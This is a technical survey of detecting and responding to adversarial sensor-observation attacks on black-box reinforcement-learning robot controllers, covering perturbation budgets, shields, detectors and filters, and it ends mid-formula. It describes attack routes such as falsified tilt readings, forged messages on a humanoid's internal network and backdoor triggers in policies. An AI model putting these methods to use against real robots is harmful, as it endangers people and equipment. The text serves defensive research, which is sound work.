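# Detecting adversarial observations when the controller is a black box and its environment is unknown

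## Controllers, observations and two kinds of attack

A controller is a program that reads measurements from a physical system and decides, many times a second, what the system does next. In robots, drones and vehicles, the controller is now often a neural network that engineers have trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward when they work well. Such a controller can fail, even after working well, if someone pushes the system into an unusual position or tampers with its measurements.

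Detecting adversarial observations means noticing such an attack from the controller's inputs while the system is running, ideally before it causes damage. This is hardest for an owner who acquired the controller as a finished product. The controller is then a black box whose inputs and outputs the owner can see but whose internal workings are hidden, and nobody has written down the equations for the environment it acts in.

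### The control loop

The Unitree G1, for example, is a humanoid robot that must stay upright while it walks. In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a single network to make it walk, run and get up after a fall. ("Adversarial" in the title refers to a training technique, not to attacks.) The network receives a frame of 96 numbers fifty times a second. Of these, 87 are the position, velocity and last command of each of the 29 joints. The other nine describe how fast the body is turning, which way gravity pulls relative to the body, and what velocity the operator has asked for. The network uses the four latest frames, 384 numbers in all, and returns a target position for each joint. A simple conventional controller at each joint then drives the motor towards its target.

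The parts of this loop have standard names. The state, s, is the true condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given step. The observation, o, is what the network receives about the state. The network itself is the policy, written π_o, and its output is the action, a. The rule by which a state and an action produce the next state is called the dynamics, P. One turn of the loop at step t is then:

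oₜ = h(sₜ)

aₜ = π_o(oₜ)

sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

Here h represents the sensors, and ~ means that the same action in the same state can, by chance, lead to different next states. The state contains more than the observation does. For example, the 96 numbers in the observation don't include the height of the G1's body above the floor or the friction under its feet, though both strongly affect whether it falls.

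Training adjusts the policy to increase its return, the sum of the rewards over a run. Lu and colleagues reward the robot for keeping to the commanded velocity, moving smoothly and holding a good posture, and penalise it for using energy and for falling. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a reward one second, or 50 steps, away is multiplied by about 0.6.

Safety is separate from the return, and is usually a yes-or-no condition on the state. For example, the simulated humanoid that Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2020) used in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* is safe as long as its body's height stays above 0.78. The distinction matters when reading results because an attack can cause safety violations without lowering the return at all, as Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstration-Guided Observation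 Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*.

### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change everything would always succeed, so researchers assume a limit. This limit, the perturbation budget ε, is the largest change the attacker can make to a state or an observation.

Suppose the policy receives three readings: a forward tilt of 0.02 radians, a sideways tilt of −0.01 radians, and a forward rotation of 0.10 radians per second. With ε = 0.05, the attacker may change the forward tilt to any value from −0.03 to 0.07, the sideways tilt to any value from −0.06 to 0.04, and the rotation to any value from 0.05 to 0.15, all at the same time. Changing a single reading by 0.06 exceeds the limit, even if the other two stay the same. Mathematicians call the size of the largest change to any one reading the L∞ norm of the change, and most work on attacked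 controllers uses this measure.

The same ε means something very different under other measures. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) also tests an L1 limit, which caps the total size of all changes at ε times the number of readings. With three readings the total is 0.15, and the attacker may put all of it into the forward tilt and report 0.17 radians, nearly ten degrees. With the G1's 96 readings the total is 4.8, which is more than three quarters of a full turn if it all goes into one angle.

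The meaning of a limit also depends on the units. A change of 0.05 is about three degrees for a tilt, but it means something different for a speed. Fan and colleagues apply their limit to the raw readings, so they need a separate limit for each task. They use 0.003 to 0.007 in a driving simulator, and up to 0.20 for some simulated cars and drones. Xiong and colleagues found their ε by experiment. For each simulated robot they started at 0.001, ran every available policy 1,000 times from slightly altered starting states, and raised ε in steps of 0.0005 until every policy had failed at least once. They ended with 0.001 for the humanoid and 0.02 for a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. An ε chosen this way measures how fragile the policies are. It has little to do with what a real attacker could do, and a larger ε in one paper than in another doesn't indicate a stronger attack.

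### A real shove and a false reading

There are two quite different things that an attacker can do within such a budget.

In a displaced-state attack the robot really moves. Somebody shoves it, or it steps on a bump, and the sensors report its new position truthfully. At some step k the true state sₖ gives way to a nearby state s′, and the policy has to carry on from there:

s′ = sₖ + d, with ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε

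aₜ = π_o(h(sₜ)) and sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ) from then on, starting at s′

Xiong and colleagues studied this attack in 2020. They count it as successful if the unaltered policy, starting from s′, eventually reaches an unsafe state. Most displacements do no harm. When they placed their simulated humanoid at random in states within ε of its normal path, 0.38% of the tries ended in a safety violation. A guided search, which used earlier results to choose each new try, raised this to 2.00%. For one policy that controlled a four-legged "ant", the same search raised the rate from 2.82% to 14.83%. *SafeFall* (2025) also describes push tests on a physical robot, a G1, which recovered from some shoves and fell after others.

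In a false-observation attack the robot stays where it was and the reading changes. The attacker adds an error δ to the observation:

aₜ = π_o(oₜ + δₜ), with ‖δₜ‖∞ ≤ ε

sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ)

The second line still contains the true state sₜ, so the next state depends on where the robot really is, even though the policy chose its action for a different state. Xiao, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe realistic routes for such an attack, including malware in the software that processes camera images and interference with the wireless link between a robot and its computer.

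The distinction matters because the same correction can help in one case and do harm in the other. Suppose somebody pushes the G1 so that it leans forward by 0.05 radians. The sensors read 0.05, the policy moves the legs to bring the body back, and the robot recovers. Now suppose the robot is standing upright and an attacker adds 0.05 to the reading. The policy receives the same number and makes the same correction, which tips the robot backwards. A detector that looked only at this one reading could not tell the two situations apart.

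A false observation can do harm only by changing the policy's action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that the loss of return is at most a constant times the largest gap between the policy's action probabilities under a true observation and under a permitted false one. The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the constant is 19,802 times the largest reward for a single step, while no loss can exceed 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the gap is below about one per cent. But a gap of zero guarantees a loss of zero. There is no such guarantee for a shove, because it moves the robot whatever the policy does.

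A false observation soon produces a displaced state. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, measured this on simulated robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They added a small optimised pattern to the camera images, then removed it and let the policy continue with clean images from the arm's new position. After the pattern had misled the policy for two seconds, the arm could still complete its task in 36.2% of 69 episodes. To test whether any errors of that size would do the same damage, they also ran the arm with random errors of equal size, and 89.9% of those episodes remained recoverable. With errors of equal size in one fixed random direction, the figure was 87.0%. The pattern had evidently moved the arm into an unusually bad state, and correcting the camera image afterwards often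 did not bring it back, which is one reason why each kind of attack needs its own response.

### Confusing names and border cases

Researchers' names for these attacks do not reliably distinguish false observations from displaced states. Zhang and colleagues use "state-adversarial" for false observations, while Xiong and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, use "adversarial state attack" for displaced states. Xiong and the same three colleagues then studied false observations in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (2022). Both of their papers include a "detector", but the two detect different kinds of attack, so a success rate from one is no evidence about the other.

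Two other papers study attacks that change the environment's actual state. In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) rearranged the kitchen in a cooking game before play began, for instance by leaving an onion on an empty counter, and the rewards of standard agents fell sharply. *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) combines false observations with changes of state. An algorithm computes a harmful false observation, and the simulator then moves to a state whose true reading is approximately that observation.

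| Work | Its term | What the attacker changes |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues (2020) | adversarial state attack | the true state (displaced state) |
| Zhang and colleagues | state-adversarial | only the reading (false observation) |
| Xiong and colleagues (2022) | observation attack | only the reading (false observation) |
| Wang and Liu | environmental state perturbation | the surroundings at the start (displaced state) |
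| *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* | adversarial attack applied to the dynamics | the true state, to match a computed reading (displaced state) |

Some attacks don't fit neatly into either kind. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that placing a textured ball, three centimetres across, in the scene in front of two current robot models lowered average success rates by 31 to 40%. The ball was real and the camera recorded it correctly, but its pattern misled the models much as a false image would. An attacker may also change the dynamics. Xiao and colleagues mention altering a road surface or a robot's weight distribution, after which the same actions have different results even though the sensor readings are true.

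A third case is a backdoored policy. Someone has interfered with its training, for example by tampering with the data, so that it behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input and then misbehaves. The observation containing the trigger may be accurate, for example when the trigger is a real sign on a wall. *BadWAM* (Li, Yang and Wang, 2026) excludes such training-time attacks, which is reasonable for a study of attacks on a running system. The owner of a black-box policy cannot set them aside so easily, because the owner cannot inspect the weights for a backdoor.

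### From video games to walking robots

Huang and colleagues were the first to demonstrate observation attacks on trained policies, in 2017. They used four Atari games and three training algorithms, and changed the game images with a quick method that shifts every pixel in the direction that most disturbs the policy's preferred action. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changes of 0.001 per pixel, too small for a standard 8-bit image to represent, often cut the score by half or more. The attacks also worked, though less well, when computed on a different policy trained for the same game, so an attacker did not need the victim's weights. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) found that computed changes were orders of magnitude more effective than random noise in the game Pong.

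Controllers remain vulnerable after nine years of progress in training. Li and colleagues attacked world-action models, a recent type of robot policy that also predicts how the scene will develop. Small changes to the camera images, with the robot's state and dynamics left untouched, cut one model's success rate on simulated handling tasks from 96.5% to 43.1%. They do not claim that physical objects could produce the same changes, so the result applies to an attacker who can already alter the image stream. Fan and colleagues attacked policies trained to respect safety limits. Their attacker had only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task environment to practise in, and never queried the policy. In 12 of 15 test conditions, this attack did more damage than every other attack with the same access.

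In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote programs to attack a simulated G1 that had to walk three metres across a flat floor. The robot completed all eight walks when it was not attacked, but failed 30 of 40 when it was attacked and had no defence. Those attacks included forged motor commands as well as false sensor readings, so the figure overstates the effect of false observations alone, but falsified readings from the robot's tilt and rotation sensors were enough to make it fall. The attackers were assumed to be able to send messages on the robot's internal network, which is a strong assumption but a plausible one. Benaharon and colleagues cite a February 2026 security advisory about another Unitree robot, the four-legged Go2, whose programming interface accepted commands from nearby devices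 without credentials.

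## What the defender can use when policy and dynamics are hidden

In most research on attacked controllers, "black box" means that the attacker cannot read the policy's weights, the numbers set by training. The controllers that Fan and colleagues attacked were black boxes in this sense, but their owner could still have read the weights, retrained the network or monitored it from within. The owner of a controller bought from a supplier can do none of these, regardless of what the attacker knows.

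Xiong and colleagues use "black box" in two senses in their 2020 paper. When they review earlier attacks, it means that the attacker has no gradients, which show how the output changes when an input or a weight changes slightly. When they describe their own defence, it means that the defender cannot train the policy any further. The owner of a black-box policy may therefore be unable to use a published defence against black-box attacks.

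A policy that is closed to its owner is not necessarily closed to the attacker. Robotics companies have published some of their models, though not consistently, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal* (2026). An attacker could compute false observations on a published model and try them on its unpublished successor, much as attacks on Atari policies carried over from one network to another. Nobody can say in advance how well this would work on a particular robot. But keeping the weights secret may hinder the owner more than the attacker, because the owner lacks them whether or not the attack transfers.

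### Why the owner cannot see inside

Some suppliers keep the policy on their own computers. Physical Intelligence announced such a service in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* on 13 October 2026. A customer uploads recordings of a task, starts a training run on the company's machines, and uses the resulting policy over the internet. Most of the applications in the announcement ran this way. The robot sends photos and other sensor data and receives a list of actions, but the customer never gets the weights. According to Understanding Robots, one commercial reason is that a firm that builds the robot could easily steal any weights stored on it.

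Physical Intelligence also says it can rapidly update the models behind the service. Customers will mostly welcome this, but it complicates defence. If an update changes the policy's behaviour, older recordings no longer show what is normal.

Other controllers come sealed inside a product. Understanding Robots reports that the journalist Timothy B. Lee bought the cheap version of a Unitree robot dog and could use only the controller supplied with it. Versions that accept a buyer's own programs can cost three to four times as much. A developer may also have to work with two closed systems, one controlling the other. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a robot's tasks and demonstrates it on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. Developers use the model through Google's interface, and the model sends navigation and arm commands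 through Spot's own interface.

In aviation, the obstacle is certification. The US regulator, the FAA (2024), distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which can keep changing. Learning systems may need repeated certification, according to the FAA roadmap quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. The European regulator, EASA, expects the evidence for AI in aircraft to include configuration control, which means keeping track of exactly which version is in use. An operator who retrained a certified network would no longer be using the version that passed, and would probably have to seek approval again. Operators may therefore be allowed to read the weights but not change them, which leaves them more defences than a customer who can see neither weights nor gradients.

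### From full access to actions only

An owner with the weights can retrain the policy adversarially, with a program that falsifies the observations or pushes the simulated robot during training so that the policy learns to cope. A defender without the weights can't do this, which is a serious loss. However, Xiong and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that adversarial retraining can make a policy worse when nobody is attacking, and that training a physical robot under attack can damage the robot.

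A defender who has the weights can also monitor the network's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between observation and action. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) describes a monitor for vision-language-action policies that uses a linear formula to estimate the robot's progress on its task from the activations. It raises an alarm when progress differs from what is expected, and it needs no recordings of failures. A customer who receives only actions cannot use this monitor.

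Many training methods also produce a value network, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given observation. A low estimate can mean that a running robot is about to fall. Guo and Huang (2026) point out in *PolicyGuard* that one earlier defence against backdoors depends on this network. The policy runs without it, so a supplier need not deliver it, and an owner with full access to the policy may still be unable to use value-network checks.

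#### Output probabilities

A policy that chooses among a few possible actions, as in an Atari game, usually computes a probability for each. If the supplier shares these probabilities, the defender can see how close the decision was. STRIP, a backdoor detector from image classification, needs them. Guo and Huang compared it on three Atari games with their own detector, PolicyGuard, which uses only observations and actions. They measured the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked step higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. STRIP averaged 0.900 and PolicyGuard 0.856.

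The next test used a separate harmful policy that takes over when the trigger appears, instead of training the bad behaviour into the original policy. STRIP dropped to 0.482, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868. The probabilities helped slightly against the first kind of backdoor but not against the second, so a defender without them is not necessarily much worse off.

#### Extra queries

A policy on a server will return an action for any observation, even if no robot carries the action out, so a defender can, for example, alter one reading slightly and see whether the action changes a lot. If the policy is partly random, the defender can also send the same observation several times and look at the spread of the actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that uses this spread to check whether the range of actions a policy might take at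 one moment agrees with the range a moment later.

With enough queries, a defender can estimate a policy's gradients without seeing its weights. If the policy is deterministic, the defender raises one reading slightly, divides the change in the action by the change in the reading, and repeats this for every reading. The G1's walking policy takes 384 numbers as input, so each observation would need 384 extra queries. At fifty observations a second, that makes 19,200 queries a second, which is too many to run while the robot is walking, but the defender can estimate gradients beforehand on stored observations.

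Suppliers have reasons to limit such queries. Understanding Robots notes that open access to a model gives competitors a chance to replicate it, and a defender who sends thousands of artificial observations looks much like a competitor trying to copy the model. Queries also add delay, and even half a second could cause a serious accident. A sealed controller like the one in the robot dog reads directly from its own sensors, so the owner cannot query it.

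#### Actions only

The defender still has a record of what the policy received and what it did. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the actions alone can be informative. Many robot policies return a short plan and revise it before the robot has finished carrying it out. Suppose a policy plans ten actions, the robot carries out five, and the policy then plans the next ten. The two plans overlap for five steps. ActProbe measures how much the plans differ over those steps and how large the planned movements are. A robot that keeps changing its plan, or makes unusually large corrections, is often about to fail.

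On tasks new to the detectors, ActProbe separated failing from successful runs better than every rival in all four settings, using the first quarter of each run. Several rivals read the policy's internal values. With the policy OpenVLA, for example, ActProbe scored 0.738 and the best of them scored 0.679, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. On familiar tasks, a detector that read internal values did better than ActProbe in two of five settings. Huang, Li and their co-workers suggest that these values mix the scene's appearance with the policy's behaviour, so detectors that use them adapt too closely to the tasks they have seen.

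These were ordinary failures, though, with no attacker involved. A false observation can produce a smooth, confident plan that is wrong for the robot's true position, and neither of ActProbe's two measurements would necessarily rise.

If a policy always returns the same action for the same observation, and the detector receives the same observation as the policy, the action adds no information about an attack beyond what the observation contains. Recording actions is still useful because it shows which changes in the readings affect the policy's actions, but it cannot reveal that a reading is false if the reading itself gives no sign of it.

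### From equations to nothing at all

Access to the environment varies just as much, and the strongest guarantees require equations for its dynamics. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses a 100-litre water tank as an example. The controller opens and closes a valve and must never let the tank become full or empty. With the valve open, one or two litres flow in at each step, and at most one litre flows out. The controller must also wait between valve movements to protect the hardware.

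Suppose an opened valve has to stay open for three steps. In the worst case, two litres flow in at each step and nothing flows out, so the tank gains six litres. If it holds 94 litres, it may reach 100, so opening the valve is safe only up to 93 litres. Reachability analysis works out every state a system might reach in this way. A verified shield uses the result to block unsafe actions, here by keeping the valve closed from 94 litres upwards.

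This calculation requires the flow rates. Waga and colleagues observe that most shields for reinforcement learning assume that at least part of a system model is available and that formally analyzing it is feasible. The analysis is often infeasible even when a model is available. According to Xiong and colleagues (2020), verified shields do not scale to systems with many dimensions, so full equations for a humanoid robot might not help much. Waga and colleagues' method instead learns an approximate model from experience, but only while the controller is still in training.

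#### A simulator that runs but cannot be read

In their 2020 paper, Xiong and colleagues call the dynamics unknown, meaning that their defence uses no equations for them, but it relies heavily on a simulator. To collect examples of dangerous states, they took a normal run of the controller and started 40 new simulations near each state along it, ten from random positions and thirty from positions chosen by a search. A run of 1,000 steps therefore needs 40,000 simulations. If each also lasts 1,000 steps, the total is 40 million steps, or more than nine days of continuous walking at the G1's fifty steps a second. At the 2% success rate of their search on the humanoid, about 800 of the simulations would yield an example of failure. The recovery policy, which takes over after an alarm, must also be trained in the simulator.

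The simulator also needs two capabilities that a physical robot lacks. It needs to start from any state the defender chooses, because each simulation begins with the robot slightly displaced. It also needs to report the true state, such as the height of the body, so that the defender can tell whether the run was safe.

The equations were available in these experiments, but Xiong and colleagues chose not to use them. The simulated robots came from PyBullet, an open-source package, and the F-16 fighter jet model was a set of known differential equations. The results are good evidence that a defender can manage without equations, but they don't show whether a defender can manage without a simulator.

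#### Clean recordings

Many owners have no faithful simulator but can record the controller at work when, as far as they know, nobody is attacking it. These recordings are enough for the detector that Xiong and colleagues built in 2022, which learns what normal sequences of observations look like without equations for the environment's dynamics or access to the policy's weights.

The same system's denoiser, which replaces a suspicious observation with an estimate of the true one after an alarm, needs much more access than the detector. To train it, Xiong and colleagues generated attacked observations by attacking the policy network itself and a Q-function, a value network that also takes the action as input. They could do this on stored recordings, without putting a robot at risk. If the policy comes without a Q-function, a defender can train one in an environment without attacks, but the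 attacks still require the policy network. The owner of a black-box policy can therefore use the detector as it is, but would have to find another way to train the denoiser.

Guo and Huang consider a case closer to such an owner's, in which the defender cannot read the policy's parameters but has a clean environment to run the policy in. Their method, PolicyGuard, learns from the observations, actions and final reward of each episode, and can assess a step before the episode ends. An earlier method, SHINE, needs the complete episode, so its results come too late to prevent harm.

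Guo and Huang collected 20,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each, or up to four million steps in total. That is little data for a video game, but collecting it on a G1 would take about 22 hours of movement, plus the time to reset the robot after each episode. Video games also provide a score that can serve as the reward, whereas the buyer of a robot controller may not know what reward its makers used and would have to choose a substitute, such as whether the robot reached its destination without falling.

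### What published defences consume

The demands of these methods differ more than the shared term "black box" suggests.

| Defence | Needed from the policy | Needed from the environment or the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Most shields for reinforcement learning, according to Waga and colleagues | actions | at least a partial model of the dynamics |
| Shield of Xiong and colleagues (2020) | actions in any state the defender chooses | a simulator that can start in any state; a safety condition |
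| Detector of Xiong and colleagues (2022) | no internal access | clean recordings of observations |
| Denoiser of Xiong and colleagues (2022) | the policy network; a Q-function | clean recordings of observations |
| PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang | actions | a clean environment; 20,000 episodes with final rewards |
| ActProbe | planned actions | 50 runs per task, each marked as success or failure; a description of the task |
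| Sentinel, in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* | the range of possible actions at each step | successful runs; a description of the task; a vision-language model |
| Monitor in *Progress Probes P²* | internal activations | no recordings of failures |

An owner who sees only inputs and outputs and has no simulator can use the 2022 detector. PolicyGuard and ActProbe are also options if the owner can collect enough runs and knows how each one ended. ActProbe and Sentinel are meant to detect failures of any kind, so their published results are weak evidence of how well they detect deliberate attacks.

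### Why a clean reference is indispensable

All these defences use recordings, a simulator or a model to establish what normal behaviour looks like. A defender who has none of these cannot detect a false observation.

Consider a wheeled robot that carries goods around a warehouse. Its controller receives one reading, the angle at which the floor rises ahead, and gives the motors more power on steeper ground. Warehouse A has a long ramp with a slope of 0.05 radians. Warehouse B is completely flat, but an attacker adds 0.05 to every reading. While the robot climbs the ramp in A, or crosses the floor in B, the records are:

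A: oₜ = 0.05 and aₜ = π_o(0.05)

B: oₜ = 0 + 0.05 = 0.05 and aₜ = π_o(0.05)

In A everything is in order. In B the robot applies climbing power on a level floor and may drive into a shelf. Yet the observations and actions are the same at every step. A detector that doesn't know which warehouse it is in must therefore treat both cases alike. Let q be the probability that it raises an alarm on this record. Then q is the chance of a false alarm in A, and 1 − q is the chance of a miss in B:

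q + (1 − q) = 1

The record is the same in both warehouses, so any detector, even one that guesses at random, is as likely to raise the alarm in A, where it would be false, as in B, where it would be correct. Its error rates in the two warehouses therefore add up to 100%. A longer record doesn't help, because it adds only more identical steps. Knowing the policy's weights wouldn't help either, since the same policy drives the robot in both warehouses.

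An hour of clean recordings is enough to show which readings are suspicious in A and in B. If the readings in B normally stay between −0.01 and 0.01, a reading of 0.05 stands out. In A, recordings of the climb contain many readings near 0.05, so a reading of zero halfway up the ramp would be suspicious.

Some readings are wrong in any environment. For example, a joint cannot bend past its mechanical stop, and a floor cannot rise at 90 degrees. A defender can use the manufacturer's limits as a reference for catching such readings, but an attacker who changes readings by only 0.05 will rarely break those limits. Sentinel uses a vision-language model for general knowledge of what progress on a task looks like, which isn't enough to determine whether a particular warehouse has a ramp. A detector could instead treat its first few minutes of operation as normal, but this works only if the attack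 starts later.

The same difficulty affects any recording that the owner only believes to be clean. If the attacker is already active in warehouse B when recording begins, the readings centre on 0.05, and the detector learns these readings as normal. It will then miss the attack and raise an alarm when the attack stops. Recordings can also go out of date without an attacker. If the owner of warehouse B installs a ramp, the old recordings no longer describe the building, and the detector will flag a true reading at every step of the climb.

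## Why detection is separated from response

Clean recordings can show that an observation is unusual, but not what the robot should do about it. Most defences for black-box controllers therefore pair a detector, which raises an alarm, with a response, which changes what happens next.

### Two places to intervene

An owner who cannot change the policy π_o can still change its inputs and outputs. A repair function can replace a suspicious observation before it reaches the policy, or a second policy can replace its action before it reaches the motors.

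Responding at every step would make a detector unnecessary, but it could sacrifice the performance the owner bought the policy for. Xiong and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2020 by varying their detector's sensitivity, which changed how often a recovery policy took over. On the simulated ant, more takeovers prevented more safety violations but sharply reduced the reward. On the humanoid and a one-legged robot called Hopper, too many takeovers also made the robot less safe. The recovery policy had learned only to return the robot to states that the original policy could handle, and it wasn't necessarily safe on its own.

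The F-16 and a simulated helicopter were exceptions, where more takeovers improved safety without reducing performance. Whether a defence needs to limit when it takes over therefore depends on how well the response performs when nothing is wrong.

### Knowing when and knowing what to do

A detector can decide when to intervene using only a model of normal behaviour, or of behaviour that ends in failure. Choosing a good action is harder because it requires knowing what different actions would lead to.

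Clean recordings contain very little of that knowledge. If the G1 never leans further than 0.1 radians during an hour of recorded walking, a lean of 0.3 radians is plainly abnormal. But the recordings don't show whether a long step to the side would let the robot recover, because it never leaned that far and never tried that step. Even in familiar positions, they mostly show the results of the actions that the original policy chose.

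The detection and response parts learn from different data, as the 2022 detector and denoiser of Xiong and colleagues did. Detecting a false reading can also take fewer sensors than correcting it, because a disagreement between two tilt sensors shows that at least one is wrong but not which one.

Engineers can also test and replace the parts separately, which is the idea behind an older design called Simplex. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes its usual form. A complex, uncertified controller normally runs the system. A decision module monitors the system's state and hands control to a simpler controller if the system is about to leave its safe region. Engineers certify the decision module and the simple controller in advance, so a fault in the complex controller does not have to be dangerous.

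The backup can be as simple as the predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre that Auto GCAS uses to stop aircraft from flying into the ground (*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). However, certifying the decision module in advance requires knowing where the safe region ends, which the owner of a black-box policy in an unknown environment usually doesn't know.

### An alarm is not an action

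*When the World Lies* (2026) points out that a controller cannot reject a suspicious observation and leave it for a person to examine, as an image classifier can. Riaño, Abad and colleagues planted backdoors in world models, which are learned simulators that a controller uses to plan its actions. When the trigger was a red patch in the camera image, the detector STRIP separated triggered from clean observations perfectly. But the robot still needed a command at that step, and STRIP did not indicate which command would be right. Another check could compare the model's prediction with the next observation, but the result would arrive only after the robot had carried out the first bad action.

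A controller can send no command at all, but this also has physical consequences, which depend on the machine. A warehouse robot that stops driving its wheels will probably come to rest safely, whereas a walking G1 whose motors go slack will fall over. Even where stopping is safe, it leaves the task unfinished. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly notes that repeating the last action or sending a dummy one does not recover the task.

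*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a survey, lists alerting a human operator as one possible response, but the operator takes time to react. If that takes two seconds, a robot that receives 50 commands a second must get through 100 steps before the operator reacts.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) presents a learned monitor that hands control of a walking robot to a separate balancing policy. Under the strongest pushes in the tests, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of failure. That is enough time for about 29 commands at 50 per second, but the warning would not help without a second policy to issue them.

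### The shield and its cost on clean runs

A shield combines the detector and the response into one function. Let Dₜ be 1 if the detector raises an alarm after the observations o₁ to oₜ, and 0 if it stays silent. The action is then:

aₜ = π_o(oₜ) if Dₜ = 0

aₜ = π_aux(oₜ) if Dₜ = 1

Here π_aux is the recovery policy. If the response repairs the observation instead, the second line becomes aₜ = π_o(r(o₁, …, oₜ)), where r is the repair function.

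This construction limits how much the shield can reduce performance when nobody is attacking. If two runs, one with the shield and one without, begin in the same state and have the same chance events, such as sensor noise, both policies receive the same first observation. If there is no alarm, the shield passes on the original action, so both robots move to the same next state. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two runs are identical until the first alarm, which must be a false alarm because there is no attack.

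Let F be the event that at least one false alarm occurs during an episode, and let G and G_s be the returns without and with the shield. All possible returns lie between m and M. Without a false alarm, G_s equals G. With one, the shield can cost at most M − m. On average, then:

E[G] − E[G_s] ≤ P(F) × (M − m)

If returns range from 0 to 1,000 and 2% of clean episodes contain a false alarm, the shield lowers the average return by at most 20 points. The same argument applies to safety. If a safe episode counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0, the range is 1, so the shield can raise the chance of an unsafe episode by at most two percentage points.

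The bound requires no knowledge of the policy or the dynamics, but it assumes that the detector doesn't delay the action. Because the runs are identical until the first alarm, the owner can estimate P(F) before switching the shield on by running the detector over recorded clean episodes and counting how many contain an alarm. The owner has to count episodes rather than steps, because a detector that rarely errs on a single step may still err somewhere in a long run.

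The bound is often very loose because it assumes that every false alarm is catastrophic. The least accurate detector in the 2022 experiments wrongly flagged about one clean observation in twenty. Runs lasted up to 1,000 steps, so almost every full-length run would have contained a false alarm, and the bound would have allowed the loss of the entire return. But the defended policies kept between 91% and 100% of their clean reward. False alarms did little harm, presumably because the denoiser changed clean observations only slightly.

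Nor does the bound say anything about attacks. A detector that never raises an alarm costs nothing on clean runs and provides no protection.

### Defences that need no detector

Xiong and colleagues (2020) argue that a defender who can neither inspect the policy nor model its environment should detect an attack before responding to it. This design is sensible, but their argument doesn't rule out others. At least four kinds of defence work without an attack detector, and each has its own requirements.

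#### Robust retraining

Adversarial retraining requires access to the controller's weights. In 2022, Xiong and colleagues compared policies defended by their detector and denoiser with policies trained by ATLA, a leading adversarial retraining method. They report that ATLA's policies scored lower on runs without attacks for every robot. When the defended policy was trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, their figures support this for four of the five robots. On HalfCheetah, for example, ATLA scored 6,294 and the defended policy 7,634. The exception was Hopper, where the two were practically equal, at 3,220 for ATLA and 3,201 for the defended policy.

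The two approaches performed similarly under attack. The detector and denoiser did better in six of ten comparisons when results were averaged over four attacks, and in five of ten when only the worst attack counted. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector.

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) found that retraining can also be ineffective when the attacker's perturbation budget allows large changes. They recommend detecting anomalies first and then escalating, as computer security teams do with intrusion alarms.

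#### Processing every observation

A defender can also filter every observation the same way, whether or not it looks suspicious. This needs no access to the policy, and the simplest filters need no training data either. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) tested several such filters on two simulated tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a motorway. Averaging the latest three observations consistently worked well, but some common defences did more harm than the attacks.

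A filter can do harm even without an attack. One filter averages the latest three tilt readings, so its output is one step out of date. If a robot is tipping over at one radian per second and receives fifty readings a second, that output is wrong by 0.02 radians. Another filter rounds each reading to one of 16 levels. If the readings run from −1 to 1 radian, neighbouring levels are more than seven degrees apart, which is far too coarse for balancing.

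Averaging weakens a brief attack. A single reading that is off by 0.05 shifts the average by only 0.017, but if the attacker adds 0.05 to every reading, the average shifts by the full 0.05. Mohan and colleagues' attacks computed each change from the current observation alone, which may have favoured averaging. Because such filters alter observations from the first step, the bound on clean-run loss doesn't apply to them.

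#### Averaging over noisy copies

In randomised smoothing, the defender adds random noise to many copies of an observation, sends them all to the policy, and averages the resulting actions. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's change, the noisy copies of the true and the false observation look much alike, so the average action changes little. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the change in the average action, as a share of the action's full range, is at most:

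2Φ(‖δ‖₂ / 2σ) − 1

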